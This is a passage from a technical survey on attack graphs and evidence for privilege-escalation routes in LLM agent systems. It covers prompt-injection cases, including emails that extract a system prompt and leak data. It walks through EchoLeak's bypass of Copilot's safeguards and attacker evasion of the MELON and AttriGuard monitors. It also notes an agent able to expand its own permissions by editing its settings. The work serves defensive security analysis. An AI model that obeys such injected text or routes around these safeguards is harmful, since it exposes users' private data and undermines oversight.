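The conclusion of each rule is a condition of the next, which makes the three steps a path.

The facts as printed would not produce this path, because Datalog treats different spellings as different agents. One agent appears as both `travelRsrch` and `travelResearch`, and another as both `itineraryGen` and `itineraryGeneration`. The shorter spellings are probably abbreviations made for the page, but the same mistake in real use would be hard to notice, since a misspelled fact causes no error message. The route would be missing from the results, and an analyst could take that to mean the system is safe.

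The second case is an application that answers email. An orchestrator agent takes the user's request ("Handle today's emails") and gives work to four others, which fetch, categorize and prioritize messages and draft replies. In a first email, the attacker threatens the categorizer with termination and tells it to include its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in its output. The drafting agent sends the result back in a reply. In a second email, the attacker asks for recent messages with subjects like "Confidential", and the drafting agent replies with the subject, sender and first 50 characters of each. ATAG's graph of this case has six conclusions, from prompt injection at the orchestrator to a data leak at the drafting agent.

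### Rules written for known attacks

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated, but they had written the rules for those attacks, and the rules refer to the attacks by name. The two cases show that Datalog can represent a multi-step attack on agents, but not that ATAG would find an attack its developers hadn't thought of.

MulVAL has less of this problem because its rules describe general methods, such as exploiting a flaw in a program that listens on the network. An existing rule therefore covers new bugs of that kind. In ATAG, adding a new attack to the database under a new name doesn't change the graph until someone also writes a rule that mentions it.

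The rules for the email case also follow the demonstration too closely. They require the data leak to come after the leak of the system prompt. If a developer stopped the categorizer from revealing its prompt, ATAG would report that the data was safe, although an attacker could still send the second email without the first. The rules also start the route at the orchestrator because the user's request arrives there, but the attacker's text arrives in the mail that the fetcher collects. A filter on the user's requests would therefore remove every route from the graph, even though it would not check any emails.

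Another drawback of relying on a list of known weaknesses is that a model version without records gets no `vulExists` facts, so the analysis finds no attack paths in an application built on it. Models change quickly. If an analyst switched the trip planner from GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, to a newer model, the route would disappear from the results simply because nobody had tested that model.

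MulVAL handles unknown flaws by letting the user add a hypothetical bug to any program and check whether the security policy still holds. For a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, checking the hypothetical bugs one at a time took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds. The equivalent for agents would be to assume that every model can be made to follow injected instructions. The graph would then no longer need the database and would depend only on connections, tools and safeguards. This assumption produces more routes, some of which may not work in practice, but it is the safer starting point because adaptive attackers easily broke the published defenses in the tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

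### Multiplying success rates

ATAG also gives every path a risk score, so that developers can deal with the riskiest first. A rule's incoming risk is the product of the risks of its conditions, where the risk of a `vulExists` fact is its success rate. The risk of a conclusion g reached by rule r is then:

risk(g) = w(r) × the product of risk(q) over all conditions q of r

Here w(r) is the rule's own risk score, which ATAG reads from a file. A path's score is the score of its last conclusion.

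Multiplying the rates is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For example, with w set to 1, a path of three steps with invented success rates of 50%, 40% and 30% scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. But if all three agents run on the same model, wording that works on one may well work on the others. In the extreme case, every attack that gets past the hardest step also gets past the other two, and the path succeeds 30% of the time. The three rates alone are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 30% for the whole path. The ranking can also be wrong, since a path through unrelated models with a true success rate of 10% would rank as riskier than this one.

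The formula also counts some weaknesses more than once. In the email case, an attack called "Context Ignoring" appears in three of the rules, and the later rules use the conclusions of the earlier ones several times. As a result, the attack's success rate is multiplied into the final score seven times. If that rate is 50% and every other factor is 1, the score for the data leak is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. The route requires the attack to work on three agents, so even if the steps were independent, the score should be 0.5³, or 12.5%.

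Gandhi and colleagues report no risk score for either case. In the email case, the database record for the attack that extracts the system prompt gives no success rate, so the rate is missing for at least one step.

### Other ways to get the rules and the graph

No later extension of MulVAL that targets agents seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. Several newer projects address the work of writing facts and rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) converts written reports of real attacks into Datalog rules, where each step's preconditions become the rule's conditions and its effects become the conclusions. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) generates facts and rules for MulVAL, but its agents are the attackers, testing ordinary networks for weaknesses. The paper leaves measuring the accuracy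 of its generated rules to future work, and a wrong rule can add a false route or hide a real one. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extends MulVAL to software supply chains. This version could be useful for agents that install packages written by strangers, but someone would have to connect its rules to rules about agents.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) starts from an architecture diagram of the agent application instead of a list of facts. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, predict threats from the diagram, and another model reasons over the results. This takes the developer much less preparation than Datalog. But a Datalog conclusion comes with the facts and rules that produced it, so a reader can check every step, which isn't guaranteed for a model's prediction.

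Some systems build the graph while the agents run. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user asks one agent to read a new text message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. SEAgent adds a node and an edge when the first agent forwards the instruction, and then blocks the call to the uninstall tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog at runtime to decide whether to allow an action, given the messages and tool results that influenced it. These graphs record what happened, so they don't depend on an analyst's guesses about connections. But they show a route only after an attack has started along it, which is too late to inform the system's design.

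### Agents that change their own permissions

A graph computed in advance is valid only while the description of the system stays accurate. An agent that installs a new tool adds a node that nobody described, and Amp, a coding agent, could give itself more rights by editing its own settings file. The analyst then has to ask whether any sequence of changes could give someone a right they shouldn't have, which computer scientists call the safety problem.

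In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine in general whether a right can leak. Their model is an access matrix and a set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix, and if so it adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and the subject's rights record the symbol on it. The commands carry out the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks could therefore tell whether any program will halt, and Turing had proved in 1936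 that no algorithm can do that.

Some restricted versions of the problem are solvable. One is the version in which each command performs only one operation, but it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof for this version wrongly assumed monotonicity, and they corrected the proof.

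Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a far more tractable model in the same year, as *Foundational Results*, a chapter in Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, recounts. In what became the take-grant model, the system is a graph whose edges carry rights, and only four operations can change it:

- **Take.** If A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- **Grant.** If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
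- **Create.** A can create a new object and hold rights over it.
- **Remove.** A can give up rights that it has.

A right can spread only along chains of "take" and "grant" edges, so a search of the graph can determine whether it can reach a given subject. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of objects. In exchange, designers cannot write their own conditions, such as requiring a second person's approval before a right passes to another subject.

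The 1976 proof rules out a single method that works for all systems whose permissions can change freely. It doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed set of tools and permissions, which Datalog can analyze. If the agent can edit its own settings or install any program, the developer can keep the analysis manageable by assuming that any route to the settings file or the installer is a route to every privileged action. That pessimistic assumption would have been accurate for Amp.

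The developer can also restrict how permissions spread. Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may pass to agents it delegates work to. These restrictions only stop new permissions from appearing, so they don't prevent a confused deputy from misusing permissions it already has.

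The power to change permissions can also be easy to overlook. Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command, and *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points out that whoever may answer such a prompt also implicitly gets the right to change the agent's policy. If another program can answer for the user, the graph needs an edge from that program to the policy, even though no administrator gave the program that right.

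## How are escalation routes found in deployed tools and their code?

ATAG, the version of MulVAL for agents, relies on an analyst to list an agent's tools and what they connect to. Developers can now connect an agent to thousands of public MCP servers, and the analyst may not know what a tool connects to if a stranger wrote it. Several groups have therefore built scanners that work out the connections by reading a tool's code, running it, or reading its description.

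An escalation route can come from a flaw inside a single server, such as a file-saving tool that an attacker can get to run commands. It can also come from a harmful chain across several servers that all work as intended, such as a web reader, a file reader and a mail sender. A flaw adds an unintended edge to the threat graph, whereas a chain uses only edges that developers added deliberately.

### Following outside input through code

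Security engineers often use taint analysis to look for flaws inside a program. The analysis marks outside data as tainted where it enters the program (the source), follows it through the program, and raises an alert if it reaches a dangerous operation (the sink). A sanitizer is a check or conversion between the source and the sink that makes the data harmless. Static taint analysis reads the code without running it.

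Suppose the office assistant gets a new tool that saves an email attachment under a name the model chooses. The analysis might go like this:

1. The name arrives as an argument of the tool, so the analysis marks it as tainted.
2. The code joins the name to a folder path. The path now contains tainted data, so it is tainted too.
3. The code passes the path to a helper function, and the taint goes with it.
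4. The helper puts the path into a command for the operating system. That is a sink, so the analysis raises an alert.

If the code rejected names containing anything other than letters and digits before step 4, the analysis could treat that check as a sanitizer and report nothing. The name counts as outside data because the model may have just read a stranger's email. This flaw would make the privileged action X possible again even if the developer had removed the assistant's tool for running commands.

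*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies taint analysis to MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It traces data from the arguments that a model passes to a tool (the sources) to 367 library functions that run commands, send web requests or open files (the sinks). It does not count a tool as flawed if the tool's stated purpose is to run commands, although such a tool would still be a privileged action in a threat graph.

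The static part of VIPER-MCP makes two passes over the code. The first finds every path from a source to a sink with no recognized sanitizer on it. Each resulting alert gives a file and a line but not the tool they belong to. To identify the tool, the second pass lists every function in the code and finds the smallest one that encloses the line in the alert. It also repeats the taint analysis and records the names of the functions at both ends of the path. The result is a short chain that links a specific tool to a kind of flaw.

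VIPER-MCP needs the tool's name because it then tries to get an agent to trigger the flaw. Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer, offers 16 tools with overlapping purposes. One of them writes files, and its code puts the file path into a command that runs with full administrator rights inside the container. An agent that picked another tool with a similar purpose would not reach that code.

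In this second phase, a language model writes test prompts and an agent acts on them, while hooks in the server record every call to a sink. VIPER-MCP rewrites the framing of the prompt if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes the test value if the agent chose the right tool but the value never reached the sink. In one case the agent kept tidying up unusual characters in an argument, but by the seventh round it passed the argument on unchanged.

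Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have received CVE numbers so far. They counted a flaw as confirmed only if the dangerous operation ran and had a visible effect. They also compared the scanner VIPER-MCP with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had found free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Safe servers flagged | Flawed servers missed |
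|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 10 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 | 83 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 of 130 | 95 of 130 |

The other two scanners don't analyze how data moves through the code. Cisco's scanner relies largely on servers' descriptions, so it flags tools that are powerful but safe and misses flaws that the descriptions don't reveal. VIPER-MCP had no false alarms partly because it requires a working demonstration of a flaw, which is impossible to produce for a safe server.

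VIPER-MCP probably misses a larger share of flawed servers than the table suggests, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 itself. If it found all of those again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%. The ten servers it missed had kinds of flaw that it does not model, such as SQL injection.

Failing to confirm a flaw is weak evidence that a server is safe. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score the test prompts, VIPER-MCP confirmed flaws in at most two of the 130 flawed servers, because the model refused to do the work. With GPT-5.4-mini instead, it confirmed flaws in 83 to 88 of them.

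### Data that comes back from a tool

VIPER-MCP follows data from the model into a tool, but data also flows from the tool back to the model. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) treats the two directions as separate problems. In request-side flow, an argument reaches a sensitive operation. In return-side flow, outside content or private data ends up in the tool's result, which the model then reads. A tool that fetches web pages has both, because the model supplies the address for the web request and then reads the text of the page.

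Their scanner, MCP-BiFlow, first has to find where each tool's code begins, which is hard because MCP servers register their tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python servers by hand and found that only 54 used the simplest form of registration. Of 100 JavaScript and TypeScript servers, 30 used it. Many of the others send every request through one general handler, which looks up the right function. MCP-BiFlow follows that lookup to analyze each tool separately.

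The scanner traces request-side flow forward from the arguments to sensitive operations, and return-side flow backward from the value the tool returns to its sources. It reports a returned value only if outside content contributed to it, since otherwise every tool that returned anything would cause an alert. Fixed rules make most of the decisions. A language model is used when the rules cannot determine whether an attacker controls a value or whether a check blocks the attack.

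MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 publicly known flaws. Four other scanners found between 1 and 11. CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose analyzer, found only one because its standard queries don't recognize where MCP tools receive input. The test included no safe servers, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate.

The larger scan gives a better idea of how often MCP-BiFlow raises false alarms. Across 15,452 repositories, it produced 549 groups of similar alerts in 424 servers. Reviewers confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers and rejected the other 431, or 79%. In the first round of review, the most common reason for rejection was that the user's input did not control where a request went (122 cases). In another 53 cases, the target was fixed or came from a configuration file. Some of the 431 may still be real flaws, because the final review applied strict standards for what to report to developers.

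Of the confirmed paths, 111 end in running code, 5 in a database query and 2 in a web request. One server fetched vulnerability reports from a public website and ran part of the response as code. That would be an edge from W to X in the office assistant's graph. The model would not have to follow any instruction, so training it to resist injections would not help.

None of the 118 is just a path from a web page to the model. Such a path is hard to report as a bug in a web reader because providing it is the tool's whole purpose. In a threat graph, however, it is the edge W→C, through which an indirect injection enters.

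### Running a server to see what it does

A static scanner can't flag problems in a server written in a language it can't parse. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tests a toolkit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers built by other developers. The toolkit's static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. Its dynamic part flagged all nine. It runs each server in an isolated container, sends it test inputs, and records the files the server opens, the commands it runs and the connections it makes.

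The zero out of seven reflects a gap in this toolkit, which searches code for keywords and patterns and does not yet support JavaScript. VIPER-MCP and MCP-BiFlow both analyze JavaScript statically.

The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks. Five of the seven JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their planted problems ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The toolkit probably detected what the servers could do in general, and might have given a similar score to a safe server with the same abilities. Huang and colleagues included no safe servers in this test, so this possibility can't be checked from their results.

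Knowing what a server can do still helps show which privileged actions to include in a graph. But a dynamic scan records only what the server does during the test, so it may miss a flaw that needs an unusual argument, which is why VIPER-MCP uses static analysis to choose what its prompts should target.

### Predicting flows from descriptions

Sometimes an analyst can't read a server's code or run the server themselves. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 (16%) ran remotely and had no package or link to source code. Testing such a server from outside can also be risky because a planted test instruction might reach other people's agents.

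Their scanner, MCPSEC, uses only the names, descriptions and argument lists of the tools. A language model guesses what data sources and storage a tool probably uses and how data moves between them. It includes doubtful guesses on purpose, so as to miss as little as possible. Ordinary code then assembles the guesses into paths and discards any that don't connect an outside source to the tool's output. Finally, the model rates each remaining path on four points:

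- whether the outside text survives intact or gets summarized
- how easily an attacker could write to the source
- whether the output is free text, which can carry instructions, or something like a number
- whether the tool filters the text

MCPSEC describes a possible attack for each path it classifies as vulnerable, so that an analyst can check it later. In a test on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers, it flagged 143. Zhang and colleagues chose open-source servers so that they could compare the predictions with the code.

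Evaluators with access to the source code judged 73.4% of the predicted attacks plausible, 24.5% implausible and 2.1% partly plausible. In most of the failures, the tool's normal processing happened to destroy the attacker's text, for example by reducing a page to an identifier or a count. Of the 143 tools, 132 had no deliberate filtering.

The evaluators then ran the tools with ordinary inputs. In 72.7% of cases, the predicted path could give the model outside text that might contain instructions. In another 14.0%, the path passed on only metadata, and in 13.3% it passed on nothing from outside.

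Zhang and colleagues also tested tools by planting harmless instructions where this was safe, and confirmed 95 as vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them, but it flagged 81% of all tools, so it would have caught about 77 of the 95 by chance. A simpler method, in which the same language model reviewed its own first answer, flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95. MCPSEC caught 13 more vulnerable tools than this method, but also flagged 32 more tools that nobody had confirmed as vulnerable.

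Neither method has a known false-alarm rate. The 82 unconfirmed tools can't be treated as safe, because they include some that the testers could not safely or practically try. The evaluators were among the paper's authors, although at least two of them judged each tool. MCPSEC assumes that descriptions are truthful, so it does not protect against a server whose author lies about what the server does.

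### Chains across harmless servers

All these scanners examine servers or tools one at a time. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for tools that an attacker could combine. In their example, a user asks an agent for recent social media posts about a conference. Instructions hidden in one post lead the agent to read a local settings file containing passwords for online services and email the file to the attacker. The social media, file-reading and email tools all work correctly.

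The attack needs the same three capabilities that Willison identified as the conditions for data theft. To see how common they are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three people checked its answers. They then ran the tools that seemed risky and kept those that had the capability. Zhao and colleagues found 1,062 risky tools in 370 (27.2%) of the servers.

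| Capability | Servers with it | Servers with only this one | Edge in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 128 | 121 | W→C |
| Read private data | 155 | 149 | F→C |
| Send data out | 96 | 89 | C→S |

Only two servers had all three capabilities, but an attacker can use a separate server for each. The servers with exactly one capability allow 121 × 149 × 89 combinations, or about 1.6 million. Multiplying the totals in the first column of numbers gives about 1.9 million, which includes combinations where the same server provides two or three of the capabilities.

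A triple matters only if a single agent has all its tools. Five servers picked at random from the census would have roughly a 5% chance of covering all three capabilities, and ten would have roughly a 20% chance. Real users don't pick at random, though, and office work naturally combines web pages, files and mail. Some agents also come with their own tools for reading files or running commands, so they need fewer outside servers to complete a chain.

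The census may well undercount risky tools, because the researchers could only confirm a tool by running it. The first sorting marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others needed complicated setups or did not run reliably.

Reviewing servers one at a time misses these chains because no single server has anything to fix. A reviewer who rejected only servers with all three capabilities would reject two servers and approve every server in the 1.6 million triples. Scanners for malicious servers don't help either, since none of the servers has to be malicious. Taint analysis of a server's code stops where the tool returns its result. The text of a web page can then influence a call to a different server through the model's context, and that connection isn't in any server's code.

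A developer can find the chains by labeling each tool with its capabilities and checking the labels of all the tools that one agent has, without examining 1.6 million triples. The labels can serve as facts for a Datalog program like the one for the office assistant, whose rule for leaks already combines the three conditions. The labels must be correct, and the developer has to check them again whenever someone connects another server.

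### From a flow to an attack

A scan can show that a stranger's text can reach the model, or that an argument from the model can reach a dangerous operation, but it can't show that the model will follow the stranger's instructions.

Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from real tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which they had set to act without asking for approval. The planted text reached the model every time, but private data leaked in only 36 of the 100 runs. Nine of the ten chains worked at least once. The most reliable, which combined a web reader, a file reader and Gmail, worked in eight of its ten runs. The one that never worked required the agent to read a web page, look up work plans and then create a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think that such unrelated tools make it hard to lead a model from one step to the next,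 so many of the 1.6 million triples may be of little use to an attacker.

The choice of model made an even bigger difference. In the chain linking web, file and Gmail tools, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. All three models had the same tools, and therefore the same edges in the graph. These runs used only three fixed prompts, so they don't show that GPT-5 or Claude would withstand an attacker who kept adjusting the wording.

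VIPER-MCP's confirmations leave a different gap. Its test prompts went directly to the agent, as if the user had typed them. The tests therefore show that an agent can be led to trigger the flaw, but not that the same words would work if hidden in an email. Zhang and colleagues avoid depending on any one model by counting a tool as vulnerable if an attacker's text can reach the model through it in a form that could work as an instruction. Their 95 confirmed tools therefore stay on the list even if the agent's model ignores every such instruction. Checking whether the model ignores them requires testing the whole agent.

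## What evidence shows that a route in the graph is real?

Many published experiments test one or two steps of a route instead of the whole agent. Matsuoka combines such experiments in a single attack graph. Under Matsuoka's rule, evidence for every edge of a path shows that each step is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the path or that a step succeeds as often after the others as it did alone.

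The office assistant's memory route, E→C1→M→C2→S, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that in one experiment an email's instructions reach an agent's notes 80% of the time, and in another an agent obeys instructions planted directly in its notes 80% of the time. Both results could be correct even if the full route never works. For example, the first agent might shorten its notes and drop the wording that the second agent responds to. Neither experiment tested whether the same text survives every step, as the route requires.

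Matsuoka grades the evidence for each edge on four levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Researchers deliberately built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions |
| B | A real product or published component showed the weakness, but nobody has established malicious intent or how common it is |
| C | Something happened outside the laboratory, such as a confirmed malicious release, a leak of users' information or damage to a real system |
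| D | Someone asserted a capability or motive without a reproducible observation |

A path reaches Level C only if a single real incident passes through all its defining steps and investigators can tell whether the model, its context, the surrounding software or ordinary malicious code was responsible. Several Level C incidents that each cover part of the path are not enough.

Matsuoka applies the rule to his scenario in which a later message activates a dormant destructive rule. He calls it Order 66, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns a clone army against its commanders. In the sources he reviewed, he found no public case of the whole sequence and no forensic investigation confirming a trained-in backdoor in any released model. Parts of the scenario have Level C evidence, including a worm that spread through software packages and could wipe a user's home directory.

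The grades involve some judgment. The AgentWorm test attacked an unmodified copy of the agent OpenClaw on an isolated network. Matsuoka grades the test A, although his definition of Level B mentions unmodified frameworks. AgentWorm is stronger evidence than a set of separate experiments because the researchers measured a whole route, from one message to a changed startup file to other agents, and reported an end-to-end success rate of 63%.

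### Running the agent again without the user's request

When an agent reads an email and then sends a message, either the email or the user's request may have caused the message, and the order of events doesn't show which. Researchers can test this by changing the email or the request, running the agent again, and checking whether the same tool call appears. They developed these tests to defend running agents, but an engineer can also use them to check an edge in a threat graph.

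Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request. Let T be the user's task, A the agent's past actions and O the results its tools have returned. Under a successful injection, the next action depends almost entirely on O:

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O)

In normal operation, the probability on the left is much higher than the one on the right, because the agent has no reason to take the action without the request.

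Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarize today's mail, and one message tells it to send a private file to a stranger. MELON would check the assistant's next step like this:

1. It combines all the tool results so far, including the hostile message, into one block of text.
2. It runs the model on that block with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, in place of the user's request.
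3. It saves any tool calls that this masked run produces.
4. It compares each call in the original run with every saved call, using a numerical measure of how similar the two are. If the similarity is above a threshold, MELON reports an attack.

The calls are saved because the two runs may follow the hostile instructions at different times. The masked run has no other task, so it may follow them at once, while the original run may finish the summary first. Step 4 compares the runs because many injections produce a call in the masked run but fail to distract an agent that has another task. For a threat graph, a call in the masked run alone shows that the text contains a usable instruction, and a matching call in the original run is evidence that the agent followed it.

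Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, MELON combined with a defensive prompt reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, and the agent still completed 68.72% of users' tasks under attack.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested MELON with two other models and reported less favorable results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 0.26% of attacks succeeded across four fixed attack types. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 10.46%, compared with 15.48% for an agent with no defense. When an automated attacker could revise its text up to 200 times per case, it defeated MELON on Gemini in 50 of 61 cases.

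### Weakening the outside text

He and colleagues' own defense, AttriGuard, keeps the user's request and changes the outside text. Deleting that text would break ordinary tasks, since an agent that has to pay Alice may need to look up her account number. AttriGuard therefore has a language model rewrite the text so that it keeps its facts but loses its force as an instruction. The rewriting has three levels, each adding a step:

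1. Turn structured data that looks like a tool call into plain sentences.
2. Change "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says someone should send the report.
3. Weaken claims that an action is necessary, so that "payment is required" becomes a claim that payment is relevant.

The agent then chooses its next step again, this time from the rewritten text. AttriGuard copies the agent's past actions into this second run so small differences in planning don't build up.

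Ideally, AttriGuard would measure what He and colleagues call the control effect of the outside text on a tool call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the chance of the call with the original text, and p₀(c) is the chance after the text is rewritten so that it can't give instructions. If rewriting reduces a call's chance from 90% to 3%, the control effect is ln 30, or about 3.4. If the chance stays the same, the effect is zero. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model once more and looks for an equivalent call. An exact match passes. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the request.

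AttriGuard stopped all four fixed attack types on AgentDojo. With no attack, the agent completed 67% of tasks on Gemini with AttriGuard and 58% without it. On Llama, it completed 54% with AttriGuard and 60% without it. The automated attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. When He and colleagues raised the limit on Gemini to 500 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in only 4 cases against AttriGuard, but in 55 against MELON.

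These tests excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. Some needed no tool call, and in others the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in an untrusted document. A threat graph must include the second kind, because a stranger who can edit the document can choose the agent's actions.

### When a rerun gives the wrong answer

A legitimate call can be missing from the second run by chance. He and colleagues set the models to be as predictable as possible and still saw results vary, so they ran their main tests five times. Longer tasks are more likely to have at least one legitimate call go missing. Suppose each legitimate call has a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others. A task with 18 calls then has an 83% chance of raising no false alarm. If each call has a 90% chance of passing, that falls to 15%. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls, AttriGuard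 reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed by roughly 20%.

Running the test several times would give a better estimate, but even one rerun takes a lot of time and computation. AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. On Llama, it also doubled the amount of text the agent's model had to read.

Reruns can also mislead when an action has more than one sufficient cause. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other, and the agent still makes the call. An engineer who tests the emails one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of ten pieces of text would take 1,024 runs. AttriGuard avoids this problem by weakening all the outside text at once, which shows that outside text caused the call but not which piece did.

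The user's request can be a sufficient cause too. If both tests worked perfectly, they would still disagree in two of four situations:

| Call appears without outside instructions? | Call appears without the user's request? | MELON | AttriGuard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Allows | Allows | The user orders a payment and a tool supplies the account number |
| No | Yes | Flags | Flags | An email tells the assistant to send out a private file |
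| Yes | Yes | Flags | Allows | The user and an email both tell the assistant to open the same page |
| No | No | Allows | Flags | An email tells the assistant to forward any invoice the user asks about |

The case in the last row lets an attacker evade MELON, because the instruction has no effect once the user's request is removed. AttriGuard allows any call that still appears after the rewriting, as in the first and third rows, and all the successful attacks on it used such a call. In each, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a certain website, and the text only had to mention that the site had more information. The agent then visited the site as part of its research for the user.

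A rerun also can't show whether the user authorized an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 24 pairs of cases. In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay Alice. The user gives her account number in one version, and the agent gets the same number from a legitimate tool in the other. The payment is identical and equally authorized in both.

They scored the cases with a reconstruction of CausalArmor, a defense that removes each source in turn and compares how much the request and the outside text each support the action. Using the number from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change shifted the score about twice as much as sending the money to someone else did. At a threshold that avoided all false alarms, the score caught 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with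 one model and 18 with the other.

On the same 24 cases, AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorized calls and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones. The sample is too small to show that it really blocks authorized calls more often. The model that judges inexact matches partly separated the two, rejecting 86 of the 101 unauthorized calls it reviewed and 112 of the 169 authorized ones. But 138 unauthorized calls matched the second run exactly and passed without review, compared with 70 authorized ones, so AttriGuard as a whole did not clearly separate them. It did better in a live test on 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text, where it cut unauthorized outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. A rerun is therefore useful evidence that an edge carries influence, but not that the influence is an escalation.

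### EchoLeak and the retrieval route

Some routes have better evidence because someone has followed them from start to finish in a real product. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider's email make Copilot leak private data without the victim clicking anything. It is separate from the earlier Copilot attack, which required the victim to click a link.

To show the attack, the office assistant's graph needs one more node, V, for the browser that displays Copilot's answers. The route then runs E→R→C→V and out to the attacker. The private data comes from the victim's documents, which Copilot can access. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past each of a series of safeguards.

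| Edge | Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| E→R→C | A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The instructions were subtle, in an email that looked harmless |
| C→V | Protection against links that carry data out | The link used a different notation, which puts the address in a separate place |
| V→outside | A browser rule listing the sites a page may load content from | The image request went through a Microsoft Teams domain on the list |

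Anyone who had read about adaptive attacks could have expected the classifier to fail, but the last edge was unexpected. Browsers load images automatically, and the browser rule limited those loads to listed sites. The rule stops data from leaving that way only if none of the listed sites can forward a request elsewhere, a condition an analyst could reasonably have missed. A graph should therefore treat a listed site that forwards requests as an exit.

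Microsoft has patched the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from that which edge is gone. Removing the Teams domain from the list would close this exit but leave the email's path to the model open. Turning off automatic image loading would stop the version that needs no click, but the victim could still click the link.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but Matsuoka found no established case of anyone using it against customers. He grades it B despite Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how bad the flaw could be, not how often attackers have used it. The demonstration still satisfies his composition rule for this one route, because the same email passed through every step in the same product.

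### Mini Shai-Hulud and the tool route

Mini Shai-Hulud was a real attack that, according to Matsuoka, compromised about 323 packages in May 2026 on npm, a public registry from which programmers install JavaScript code. The malicious code stole credentials from the programmer's machine. It also added a command to the project settings of the coding agent Claude Code, which ran it whenever a session started, and another to those of the editor Visual Studio Code, which ran it whenever someone opened the project folder. Each command stole credentials again and searched the disk for more projects to infect.

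If P is the package, G is the settings file and X is running a command, the route is:

P→X1→G→X2

X1 is the package's code running for the first time, and X2 is the command that runs in a later session. The structure resembles an attack through memory, in which an agent's notes go into the context and the model can ignore them. Here, though, the software around the model reads the settings file directly and runs the commands in it. An analyst who thinks of the file as text that configures the model would draw G→C and miss the unexpected edge, G→X2.

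Defenses that work on the model, such as training it to resist injections or checking the commands it proposes, don't help, because the route never passes through C and the model proposes no commands. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model leaves the entry in place.

Deleting the malicious package cuts P→X1 but doesn't remove what the package has already written. Matsuoka concludes that recovery also requires inspecting and rebuilding startup settings, hooks and editor tasks. To cut G→X2 in future, a developer could stop installed code from changing those files, or require approval for any new startup command.

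Matsuoka grades the incident C and says it raises the evidence for attacks through agent configuration above the laboratory level. The grade applies only to that mechanism. Ordinary code copied the entries from project to project, so the incident isn't evidence that a hostile prompt can spread from one agent to another.

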